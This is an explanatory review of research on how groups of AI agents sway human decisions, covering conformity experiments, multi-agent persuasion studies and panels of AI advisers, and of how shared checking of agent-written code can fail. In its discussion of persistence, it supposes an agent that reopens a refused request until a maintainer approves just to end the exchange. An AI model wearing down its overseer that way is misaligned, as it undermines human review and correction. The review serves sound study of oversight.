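# Synthetic peer pressure and distributed oversight in teams that use AI agents

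## What counts as peer pressure and oversight in a team with AI agents

Synthetic peer pressure is pressure on a person to go along with a position because AI agents hold it or appear to hold it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes part in a task over several steps, by messages, tools or both. For example, a small open-source software project might use three agents. One has written a change to the code and submitted it as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change and ask for approval. Another has read the change, and the third has run the tests. All three then post in the team's channel, recommending that the change be accepted. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the software, has not read the code yet and must now approve or refuse the change.

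The three matching messages may move the maintainer toward approval more than any reasons they contain would on their own. It may also be unclear who is responsible for catching an error. The maintainer may assume that the reviewing agent has looked, while colleagues in the channel assume that the maintainer will. In distributed oversight, several people, agents or tools share the work of checking and stopping an AI system, and this can fail even if nobody feels any pressure.

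"Synthetic peer pressure" is a descriptive label with no settled definition. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, write of "conformity pressures" from panels of AI advisors, and other researchers write of "synthetic consensus". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, use "peer pressure" to mean pressure on AI agents rather than on people. They placed language-model agents in social networks and measured how each agent's opinions shifted in response to the others'. This work bears on the maintainer only indirectly, because agents that exchange messages before they post may have converged on one answer without any of them having checked it.

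### Conformity and Asch's lines

Conformity means changing one's stated judgement or behaviour to match a group's. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two motives for it. Under normative influence, a person conforms to fit in or avoid friction. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) quotes their description of this motive as the desire to "conform with the expectations of another". Under informational influence, a person conforms because they take the group's agreement as evidence that the group is right.

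The best-known measurements of peer pressure come from *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one of them were working with him. On 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing most of them. The 123 subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices on those 12 rounds, whereas people who match such lines without pressure err less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and some yielded nearly every time.

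Later psychologists, including Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) in *Social influences in the digital era*, have tended to treat Asch's experiment as the standard case of normative influence. But in interviews with Asch, participants described more varied reasons for yielding. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right, which is informational influence even though the correct line was in plain view. Others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, or saw the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which matters for any workplace study that relies on asking people whether an AI system swayed them.

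Asch then varied the size of the majority. Against one opponent, subjects erred 3.6% of the time; against two, 13.6%; against three, 31.8%. Adding more opponents made little difference, and with fifteen the error rate was 31.2%. Unanimity mattered more than size. One partner who answered truthfully cut errors to about a quarter of their former level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's, so part of the benefit came from the break in unanimity and not from hearing the right answer. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, subjects' errors rose to about the level of those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left the room for an appointment.

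### Resistance, and failure to check

Pressure can also backfire through reactance, which is resistance to a push that a person feels threatens their freedom to decide. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups*, an account of a Singapore experiment, offers reactance as the reason five disagreeing agents persuaded people less than three did. The larger group felt like a pile-on, so people held to their views. People who resist in this way are not necessarily judging better. If they reject a sound recommendation because too many agents made it, the number of agents is still influencing their decision.

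Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Unlike peer pressure, it can occur with a single program and no group. The subjects who conformed in Asch's experiments had looked at the lines and still went along with the group, whereas a maintainer with automation bias may approve a change without opening the file. The two can occur together, and both look the same from outside because each results in an approval on the pull request.

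Over-reliance is easier to measure. It means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong and one's own judgement was right, so measuring it requires knowing what the person thought beforehand. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore asked participants for a prediction, showed them the AI's advice, and asked again. The maintainer in the example has formed no view before reading the three messages. If the change later proves faulty, nobody can tell whether the agents talked her out of a correct judgement or she never made one.

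### Diffusion of responsibility

Who catches the error depends partly on how many people could. Diffusion of responsibility means that each member of a group does less because others could also act. The standard experiment is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were all tape recordings, and the experimenters varied how many there were. One of the speakers then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The intercom carried only one microphone at a time, so the student could not find out what any other listeners were doing.

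Of the students who believed nobody else had heard, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in. The share was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds across the three groups, which were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

Darley and Latané gave several reasons why a listener might hold back when others are listening too. No one in particular is responsible for helping or to blame for not helping. A listener who cannot see the others can also suppose that somebody is already dealing with it. This last reason applies most readily to a team channel, where a colleague's silence looks the same whether she is reading the code or has gone home. Darley and Latané judged that the students who did nothing were still undecided when the experiment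 ended, not indifferent. Many had trembling hands. Students in the larger groups said that being aware of the other listeners had made no difference to them, but the response rates contradict this.

Each person in a group can be less likely to act without making it less likely that somebody does. If *n* observers each act independently with probability *P*, at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the shares above, this comes to 85% for one observer, 86% for two and 84% for five. Four extra observers made almost no difference to the chance of help by that point, but they did delay it. A single bystander had helped about half the time by 45 seconds into the seizure, while Darley and Latané put the chance of help from a group of five by then at zero.

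The formula assumes independence, which the experiment ensured by putting its subjects in separate rooms. Checkers that share a model, or read each other's verdicts before giving their own, are more likely to miss the same fault, so the chance that at least one catches it is lower than the formula gives. The experiment cannot show whether people treat an AI agent as another bystander, because its subjects believed the recordings were fellow students.

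### Do people conform to machines?

Researchers studied a version of that question with robots before language-model agents were common, and their results conflict. Jürgen Brandstetter's team recreated Asch's experiment with robots in *A peer pressure experiment* (2014). Participants conformed to human peers in both a visual and a verbal task, but not to robot peers.

*Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar set-up. The two papers share authors, so their results are not fully independent. Four humanoid robots, each with its own clothes and voice, answered aloud before the participant did. In the verbal task the group took turns giving past tenses, and the robots always used the regular "-ed" ending, even where English does not allow it ("runned"). On verbs with only an irregular past, people working alone used the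 regular form 6% of the time, people with robot peers 11%, and people with human peers 27%. On verbs that allow both forms, such as "dived" and "dove", the figures were 39%, 43% and 59%. Neither robot figure differed significantly from the figure for people alone. However, only 19 people sat with the robots, and both differences were in the direction of conformity, so a weak effect remains possible.

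*Children conform, adults resist* (2018), a study led by the computer scientist Anna-Lisa Vollmer, again used Asch's task. Adults conformed to human peers but not to robots. Children adopted a false claim when a group of robots stated it, according to Bielefeld University (2018).

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) changed the task and got the opposite result with adults in *Humans Conform to Robots*. Thirty people played a card game with three snowman-shaped robots, each 15 centimetres tall. In each round, players saw a word and six drawings and picked the drawing they thought fitted the word best. Half the players then saw on a shared screen how many votes each drawing had received, without names. All players could then change their choice. In six of the 20 rounds, the robots all picked the same plausible drawing, which differed from the player's first choice. Players who saw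 the votes switched to the robots' drawing in 29% of those rounds, compared with 6% for players who did not.

Most of this looks informational. In one of the six rounds, all the players had chosen the same card, apparently because it fitted the word so well, and none of them switched. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the votes mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and none mentioned peer pressure. On a separate rating scale, however, they reported more pressure than the control group. Players also lost trust in the robots quickly. Those who had switched and turned out right switched again in the next such round 55% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had switched and turned out wrong. These percentages are based on roughly 26 switches by 15 people, so they indicate little more than the direction of the effect. One player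 reported going against the robots on purpose because of feeling manipulated, which is an example of reactance.

Salomons and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences between the tasks. In Asch's design the right answer is visible, so a person with no particular trust in robots has no reason to abandon it. In the card game no answer is obviously right, and the robots might have useful information. This is plausible but cannot fully explain the conflict, because Beckner and colleagues included ambiguous lines and verbs and still found no significant effect of robots.

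Other differences between the experiments may have mattered as much. Beckner's participants answered once, aloud, while the card players could revise their answer in every round. The card players also learned the correct answer each time, so they could judge the robots by their record. In the verb task, each speaker had a different verb, so participants could often copy only a pattern rather than a specific answer.

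Perceived expertise is another candidate, and there is evidence for it from Riva and colleagues. They showed people between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds, then two estimates of the number, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. One estimate was 15% too high and the other 15% too low. People's own estimates moved closer to the AI's. When the task was to judge how well a concept described an evocative image, they followed the human more. If perceived expertise is the explanation, a maintainer would give more weight to three agents' views on whether the tests pass than on whether users will like the feature.

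Nearly all of these designs surround one person with machines, which few workplaces do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to Vollmer's study in *Adults still can't resist*. They made the robots a minority in a human group and concluded that a social robot can induce normative conformity in adults after all.

### Argument, number and persistence

An agent's position can influence a person in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not work against the others. The most ordinary way is argument, where the agents give reasons that the person finds good. A maintainer who approves a change because she finds the test log convincing has not conformed to anyone, though she may still be wrong.

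A majority can sway people without giving reasons, as Asch's did. With language-model agents, the effect of numbers is hard to separate from the effect of reasons, because each additional agent usually adds text. A person who changes her mind after reading five messages instead of one may have done so because she read more arguments. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the content of the discussion constant and varying only the number of agents that delivered it. They also point out that the number of agents who agree deserves less weight than the number of people who agree, because each person in a human group is a separate source of knowledge. Anyone can set up several agents on the same source of data, so the number that agree has no bearing on whether they are right. If the three agents in the maintainer's channel run on one model and have read the same file, their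 agreement may be little better as evidence than a single message.

Persistence needs only one participant, who keeps making a request after it has been refused. Asch's results give some reason to doubt that repetition wears people down, because subjects who began by answering independently generally did not give in later, even over many rounds. But the majority in his experiments never discussed the disagreement with the subject. An agent can answer every objection within seconds and reopen a closed request. This takes whoever runs the agent almost no time or money, while each exchange takes up some of the maintainer's time. She may eventually approve the change just to end the discussion, without changing her opinion of the code, and a study that measured only opinions would not detect the agent's influence.

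## Discussions in which several agents disagree with one person

Song and colleagues tested whether a group of agents persuades people more than one agent making the same case. They chose two fairly neutral social issues: whether self-driving cars belong on public roads, and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. They wrote a fixed list of arguments for each side of each issue. They then recruited people online and randomly assigned each to talk with one, three or five AI agents. A lone agent made all the arguments, while the agents in a group took turns making them in the same order.

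The participants knew that they were talking to AI. Each agent had a name and a cartoon face, and a separate host agent introduced the topic and asked everyone for an opinion. The language model GPT-4 wrote short replies to what the participant said, using prompts meant to keep it from adding arguments. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. The two conversations together lasted about 24 minutes on average.

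### How far people moved

Participants answered five questions about each topic before and after the conversations, on a scale from 1 to 6 with no neutral option. Song and colleagues counted a change as positive when it went toward the agents:

ΔO = O(after) − O(before), if the agents supported the statement

ΔO = O(before) − O(after), if the agents opposed the statement

O is the participant's rating of the topic, and ΔO is how far that rating moves toward the agents' position. If someone rates self-driving cars at 2.4, hears the agents argue for them and then rates them at 3.0, ΔO is 0.6. If someone starts at 4.6, hears the agents argue against self-driving cars and ends at 4.2, ΔO is 0.4, even though the rating has fallen. A negative value means the person moved away from the agents' position.

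When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who talked with three agents moved an average of 0.509 points toward the agents' position, while those who talked with one moved 0.161 points away. The gap of 0.67 points is about 13% of the scale's range. Individual shifts varied by more than that, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8 points. The shift with five agents did not differ significantly from the shift with one.

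The evidence for the three-agent effect is thin. It appeared on the video-game topic, where the three-agent group moved 0.327 points toward the agents and the one-agent group moved 0.219 points away. On self-driving cars there was no sign of it (p = 0.916). Song and colleagues ran four tests of opinion change, one for each of the two topics, one for conversations in which the agents agreed with the participant and one for those in which they disagreed. The two significant results correspond to p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, which miss the 0.0125 threshold under a standard correction for four tests. The two results also share data, because many of the conversations in which the agents disagreed were about video games, so neither independently confirms the other.

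The paper gives the number of participants as 94 in one place and 93 in another. Of 104 recruits, two did not finish and eight failed an attention check, which leaves 94. The breakdown by education also adds up to 94, so 93 is probably the error, though the difference changes nothing of substance.

Opinions became more extreme when the agents took the participant's side. Song and colleagues measured how extreme each opinion was by its distance from 3.5, the middle of the scale. This distance grew by 0.580 points in the five-agent group and 0.132 in the three-agent group, a difference that would remain significant after the correction for four tests. But the increase did not grow steadily with the number of agents, since it was 0.252 in the one-agent group.

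### Pressure without persuasion

Song and colleagues also asked participants whether they had felt any pressure to agree. Some pressure was described by one of the 31 people in the one-agent group (3%), four of the 33 in the three-agent group (12%) and six of the 30 in the five-agent group (20%). One member of the five-agent group compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

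Some of this pressure came from how the groups behaved, not only from their size. Two people in the three-agent group recalled the host pointing out that the other agents all agreed, which made them feel like the odd one out. The agents in a group also praised one another's points. Neither behavior is possible with a single agent, so the experiment varied the number of agents and their open display of agreement together, while holding the arguments constant. A workplace tool that showed three separate recommendations without comment might produce less pressure.

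The questionnaire results are consistent with the comments. On a seven-point scale of normative influence, the five-agent group averaged 3.8 on self-driving cars and 3.7 on video games, against 3.1 and 2.9 for the one-agent group. Even the higher averages are just below the middle of the scale. The scores split by agreement and disagreement are not usable, because the paper gives identical averages for the two cases, 3.750 with five agents and 2.935 with one. Each participant had one conversation of each kind, so these averages should have the same mean as the averages by topic. They do not, so at least one average in each pair must be wrong.

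Informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups. About a third of the people whom the agents opposed found the arguments convincing, regardless of how many agents made them. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself, so additional agents increase pressure but not credibility. If that is right, people in this experiment discounted the agents' agreement much as they should have. However, groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest informational effect.

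### Did five agents provoke resistance?

Song and colleagues suggest that five agents created more pressure than three but failed to persuade because of reactance, the resistance of people who feel pushed. They had predicted larger shifts with groups of agents and offered this explanation after seeing the results. They did not measure reactance, and they recommend that later studies do so. NUS Computing put the point more firmly, describing people who "doubled down".

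The data give this account little support. Song and colleagues report a difference between three agents and one, but they do not report a significant difference between five agents and three, which would be needed to claim that persuasion fell. If many people had responded by holding their views more firmly, their opinions should also have become more extreme when five agents opposed them, but the groups did not differ significantly on that measure (p = 0.386). When asked how the opposing agents had influenced them, 37% of the five-agent group reported at least some change of opinion, compared with 29% with three agents and 18% with one. Asch's subjects were poor judges of their own yielding, so these answers are weak evidence, but they do not suggest a backlash.

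Age also complicates the comparison. People in the five-agent group averaged 32 years old, compared with 38 and 39 in the other two groups. Within the five-agent group, younger people tended to report more pressure, so part of the rise in pressure may be due to the group's younger age. Age does not obviously explain the lack of a shift in opinion, because where Song and colleagues found any link between age and opinion change, younger people changed their opinions more.

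Reactance may still have affected some participants, but an experiment with about 30 people per group could also produce this pattern by chance.

### One dissenter, three opponents, and dissent that spreads

The agents in Song's groups always agreed with one another. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how many of them opposed the participant. Their 127 participants lived in Britain and the United States and averaged 49 years old. Each discussed one value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Participants gave their opinion on a slider from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, once at the start and again after each of four rounds of messages from the agents.

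All three agents opposed 41 of the participants throughout the discussion. Another 43 participants had one agent against them and two on their side. For the remaining 43, one agent disagreed with the participant at the start, a second changed sides in round three, and the third did so in round four. Lee and Lee staged each change by replacing the agent's instructions, so the agents did not persuade one another.

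The agents took sides based on the participant's first answer, regardless of the truth. They would argue that koalas are bears to a person who knew otherwise, but would correct a person who had it wrong. Lee and Lee measured how far participants' opinions shifted and their confidence, but not accuracy, so a large shift could be a mistake or a correction. Experiments in which panels advise on checkable predictions can distinguish the two.

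On factual statements, people facing three opponents moved farther from their first answers, in either direction, than people who watched dissent spread, after every round. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, was 0.68 after the first round, 0.97 after the second, 1.06 after the third and 1.04 after the fourth. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Three opponents moved people reliably farther than a single dissenter did only after the third round (0.67) and the fourth (0.75). On value questions the three arrangements hardly differed, with effect sizes between 0 and 0.15.

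Adding up the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model turns these results into points on the 100-point opinion scale, averaged over the four rounds:

| Agents' positions | Factual: distance moved | Factual: net movement toward opponents | Value: distance moved | Value: net movement toward opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three opponents | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One dissenter, two supporters | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
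| Dissent that spreads | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On factual statements, one dissenter drew people toward its side about as far as three opponents did. Lee and Lee found no reliable difference in net movement between the arrangements for either kind of question. Of the people who faced three opponents on a factual statement, 24% stayed on the agents' side of their starting point in every round, 17% stayed on the far side of it, and 59% did some of each. In this group, 46% switched between agreeing and disagreeing at least once, compared with 26% of those who faced one dissenter and 37% of those who saw dissent spread, but the groups were so small that differences of this size could have arisen by chance.

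The spreading-dissent and single-dissenter arrangements were identical until round three, so any earlier difference between the two groups shows how noisy these figures are. After the first round of factual discussion, the model's estimates of movement from the starting position were 19 points for one group and 11 for the other. That eight-point gap must come from chance or from differences between the people and topics in each group. The effect of three opponents looks more reliable. After the second round, they had moved people 29 points, compared with an average of about 19 for the other two groups together. But the table gives no good reason to think that spreading dissent persuades less than a steady dissenter.

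### What participants made of the agents' agreement

Spreading dissent had a clearer effect on confidence. By the last round of the factual discussions, people who had watched dissent spread had gained more confidence than people who had faced a single dissenter throughout (*g* = 0.77). One participant wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Others found the sudden switches confusing and trusted the agents less. The agents switched sides on a fixed schedule, so the switches were not evidence of which side was right.

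In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026) write that majority consensus "inflates confidence". Their fuller results do not quite support this. In the middle rounds, three opponents changed people's confidence more than one dissenter did, but that measure counts losses as well as gains. The net gain in confidence with three opponents did not differ significantly from that in the other arrangements.

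Participants also rated agents in the one-dissenter arrangement as more trustworthy and useful than agents in the unanimous one, by at least one standard deviation. Lee and Lee partly attribute this to respect for the dissenter, but people may simply have preferred a group in which most of the agents agreed with them. The ratings combined the dissenter with the two agents that had supported the participant. Participants rated the dissenter slightly lower than the supporters, though the difference was not significant.

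The written comments are more direct evidence of reactance than Song's experiment. Lee and Lee found that when the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, participants often inferred that the pressure was coordinated and held to their views more firmly. This happened with only three agents, which according to Song's explanation is few enough to persuade without provoking resistance. A fixed threshold between three and five agents therefore seems unlikely. People may object to the appearance of coordination, which is more obvious in a larger group but can also occur in a small one.

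Some participants also distrusted the agents that agreed with them, dismissing them as "yes-men" and treating the dissenter as more independent. These participants were most likely to shift their views when the dissenter gave reasons they could check, such as exact dates and definitions. For them, at least, part of the apparent minority influence came from a better argument.

### Why the two experiments differ

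Song's participants shifted their views on social issues toward those of three agents who disagreed with them. But Lee and Lee's participants barely responded to the agents' positions on value questions, which seem much like social issues. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results, which also conflict less than they appear to.

Song's main result measures net movement toward the agents, whereas Lee and Lee's measures how far people moved in any direction. Net movement on Lee and Lee's value questions was consistent with Song's result, as participants moved a net 4 points toward three opponents but 2 points away from a single dissenter. That difference is about 7% of the scale, roughly half of Song's 13%, and it was not reliable. With such small groups, both experiments are compatible with a weak effect of the number of agents on social issues.

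The topics may also matter. Song's effect appeared on the question of whether violent games contribute to youth violence, which is partly a question of fact. If people defer to a majority mainly when they believe a right answer exists, the two experiments are consistent. But this explanation is incomplete, because three of the five questions that Song and colleagues asked about video games concerned regulation, which is a matter of policy, and the safety of self-driving cars is as much a factual matter as the effect of games. The line between fact and value is also blurred in the other experiment, which counted "Online meetings are more efficient than offline meetings" as a value question.

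The strength of people's prior opinions could produce the same pattern. Few people care much about how koalas are classified, so they can easily change their answer, whereas most people have eaten in restaurants and have settled habits about tipping. On this account, having thought about a question before protects a person's judgement, whether or not the question concerns values. Lee and Lee tried to avoid topics on which people hold extreme views, but people can also hold moderate views firmly.

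The studies also made different comparisons. Song compared three agents with one and kept the arguments the same. Lee and Lee had no condition with a single agent, and when they raised the number of opponents from one to three, they also raised the amount of opposing argument. Their majority effect on factual statements could therefore come mostly from people reading more reasons to doubt themselves, rather than from the number of opponents. Their discussions also had no host to tell the participant that everyone else agreed. If Song's effect depended on such an announcement, its absence would help explain why participants changed their views so little on value questions.

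One participant who faced three opponents commented that all the AIs had "aligned with what I already thought", which the design should have made impossible. Either the agents did not always argue the side they had been given or the participant did not notice that they disagreed. Either problem, if common, would have weakened any effect of unanimous opposition.

For the maintainer in the earlier example, the factual results matter most, because whether a change breaks existing code is a question with a right answer. But she could look at the code or run the tests herself, whereas participants in these experiments had only the discussion to rely on and lost nothing by changing their minds.

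### When another agent gives way, or does not

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, made an agent a second target of persuasion alongside the participant, whereas the agents discussed so far applied the pressure. They recruited 480 people in Japan and had a persuader agent encourage them to eat regular or balanced meals. A quarter of the participants talked with the persuader alone. The others were joined by an agent called Yuu, which began by raising doubts. In two versions Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns, and in one of those it had first chatted with the participant about everyday habits. In another version Yuu had the same kind of chat but was never persuaded.

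People whose companion, Yuu, was persuaded after a friendly chat changed their attitude to their eating habits by 0.625 points more, on a five-point scale, than people whose companion chatted but held out. But neither version with a persuaded Yuu differed significantly from the persuader working alone. Based on the reported differences, attitudes changed about 0.27 points more than that baseline in the version with the chat and about 0.16 points less in the version without it. The clearest difference from the baseline came when Yuu held out, which reduced the change by 0.358 points. The paper's title therefore overstates the effect of a persuaded companion and leaves out the effect of one that holds out.

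Participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn, and these ratings jumped when Yuu gave way. Sasaki and Inaba take this as a direct effect of Yuu's example. However, in the first two turns, while Yuu was still raising doubts, acceptance had been lower than among people who talked with the persuader alone, so part of the jump only made up for that earlier gap. Participants also gave these ratings after the conversation had ended, with the whole exchange in front of them, and may have adjusted their account of their own views to match Yuu's change of mind.

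The effect of the unpersuaded agent resembles Asch's finding that people resisted a majority much more easily when one partner broke its unanimity. The comparison is loose, because Yuu faced a single persuader and the subject was diet. Still, if the same thing happens in a team channel, one reviewing agent that withholds approval could do more to help a doubtful maintainer hold out than another approving agent would do to persuade her. This would be useful if her doubt is justified but would delay a sound change otherwise.

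## Decisions made with advice from several AIs

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can tell whether a panel of AIs corrected a person's mistake or talked the person out of a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba put such questions to 348 online workers, in Japanese. Each worker made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether someone had a high income, whether an offender would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Workers answered each case before and after reading advice from one, three or five AIs, and rated their confidence both times.

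Each adviser was right about 70% of the time. The predictions came from decision trees, simple programs that sort a case by a series of tests. A language model wrote the explanations that participants read. Tsuchiya and Baba drew the trees at random from a pool of similarly accurate ones that sometimes disagreed.

### One adviser, three or five

People's first answers were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, their final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one (p = 0.012). On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one (p = 0.002). That is one and a half or two more right answers out of 50. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

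Anyone who copied a single adviser would have been correct about 70% of the time. On dating, the typical participant did slightly worse even with three advisers, so people were ignoring some good advice.

Better advice alone could explain the gain from three advisers. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, and participants relied on a panel about as much as on a single adviser. By the same reasoning, five advisers should have helped more, since their majority would be right 83.7% of the time. They did not, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest this is because panels of five often split three to two, which left people hesitant. They recommend keeping panels small.

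The evidence for that recommendation is weak. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, and the paper reports no significant difference between five advisers and three. On dating, five advisers did better than one, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). On income, people who initially disagreed with a panel of five ended up right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a panel of three and 54% for a single adviser. These differences are not significant either, but they don't suggest that five opinions overwhelmed people.

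### How researchers measure reliance

Two simple measures are common. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out that neither accounts for whether the AI was right.

Two further measures do. Max Schemmer and colleagues defined them in 2023, according to *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas that amount to the following:

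Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong answers corrected by following the AI ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a person disagrees with the AI 20 times, and the AI is right in 12 of those cases. She switches to the AI's answer in nine of the 12 and in six of the other eight. Her RAIR is 9/12, or 75%, and her RSR is 2/8, or 25%. Over-reliance is 100% minus the RSR, or 75%. She ends up right in 11 of the 20 cases, so her accuracy with initial disagreement, another measure that He and colleagues use, is 55%.

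This person follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so her two scores add up to 100%. On yes-or-no questions, a sum above 100% means that she follows good advice more often than bad. A person can raise one score and lower the other by becoming more or less willing to switch, without getting better at spotting errors.

### Unanimous and divided panels

Tsuchiya and Baba treated the majority's answer as the panel's answer. On income with three advisers, people who disagreed with the panel switched in 84% of cases when it was unanimous and 44% when it was divided. When they were right and the panel was wrong, they kept their answer in only 21% of cases against a unanimous panel but in 60% against a divided one. The other tasks and the larger panels showed a broadly similar pattern:

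| Panel's split | Income: RAIR / RSR | Reoffending: RAIR / RSR | Dating: RAIR / RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 90% / 21% | 54% / 42% | 59% / 32% |
| 2 to 1 | 46% / 60% | 31% / 75% | 37% / 65% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% / 20% | 68% / 58% | 63% / 44% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% / 51% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 62% |
| 3 to 2 | 31% / 68% | 22% / 84% | 24% / 67% |

When one of five advisers dissented, the share of disagreements in which people switched their answers fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The fall on income, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant. When the advisers split three to two, people switched in only 21% to 30% of disagreements.

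The two scores in each cell add up to between 85% and 131%, with an average of 105%. People followed the panel much more when it was unanimous, but for any given split they were barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad. They seem to have decided whether to switch mainly by how many advisers agreed.

Some of these percentages rest on very few people. For dating with a unanimous panel of five, the average RSR of 44% has a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, which is possible for scores between 0 and 100% only in a sample of ten or fewer. The 50% for reoffending with one dissenter also comes from a sample that small. Few participants can have been right when all five advisers were wrong, which is the case that matters most for over-reliance.

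Whether the advisers agreed also affected people's confidence. On the income task, a unanimous panel of three raised confidence from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, and a divided panel lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. With five advisers, a single dissenter did not lower confidence on any task, but a three-to-two split lowered it on the income and reoffending tasks.

Few participants felt pressured by the AIs, and average ratings of that pressure were between 1.0 and 1.6 on the same scale. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more in only one of the nine groups, the one that predicted reoffending with five advisers. In two other groups, people who rated the AIs as more intelligent switched significantly more. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret these results as a mixture of normative and informational conformity. But with 18 correlations tested, chance would produce about one significant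 result, so the three they found are only modest evidence of either kind of conformity.

Participants also had good reason to treat the majority's advice as evidence. Some said they were counting votes, which is sensible if the advisers' errors are at least partly independent.

### Faces and names

A further 88 people received advice from three AIs that had photographs of human faces, names and a conversational tone. Tsuchiya and Baba compared them with the earlier participants who had used plain panels of three AIs, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on any task. The switch fraction was 63% against 64% on income, 41% against 40% on reoffending and 52% against 45% on dating.

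The presentation did make the advisers seem more human. In a separate check with 61 people, ratings of whether the AI had a personality rose from 1.4 to 4.1 out of 6, while ratings of its competence hardly changed. If people follow a panel mainly because they think it is well informed, a face and a name should have little effect on whether they follow it. But people with the human-like panel reported more control over their decisions on income and found the advice more useful on dating. The comparison group came from the earlier study, so some of these differences could be due to recruitment at a different time.

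### Agreement or easier cases?

Tsuchiya and Baba let the panel's agreement vary with the case instead of setting it themselves, and trees are more likely to be unanimous about an easy case than a hard one. On income, people were already more confident before they saw a unanimous panel of three (3.90) than before they saw a divided one (3.47). Someone who contradicts the panel on an easy case has probably made a mistake, in which case switching is right.

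The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the panels were unanimous. On income with three advisers, final answers matched the panel's 97% of the time when it was unanimous, 73% when it was divided and 89% overall, which implies that the panel was unanimous in about two-thirds of cases. The same calculation gives 62% for reoffending and 54% for dating. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous in only 37% of cases.

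Easy cases and shared mistakes could both produce this extra agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba found that unanimous panels of five were highly accurate, which suggests that much of the extra agreement came from easy cases. People who gave more weight to unanimous advice were therefore responding partly to a real sign of accuracy.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement was no sign of accuracy. Seeing the assessments agree still made participants follow the advice more, whether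 it was right or wrong.

This is good evidence that people respond to visible agreement even when it is unrelated to accuracy. However, seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's participants relied much less on divided panels. The drop in their study may therefore be partly due to harder cases. The results may also differ because the car buyers saw two parts of one system that still gave a single recommendation, while a dissenting adviser recommends the opposite answer.

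### What one dissenting adviser is worth

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a minority opinion eases conformity and can improve accuracy. The first claim is plausible, but their figures don't establish the second. With three advisers, people who initially disagreed with the panel ended up right slightly more often when it was unanimous (57%, 53% and 57% on the three tasks) than when it was divided (51%, 47% and 48%). Answers improved after people saw advice from divided panels of three, but nobody tested whether hiding the dissenting message would have improved them more on the same cases.

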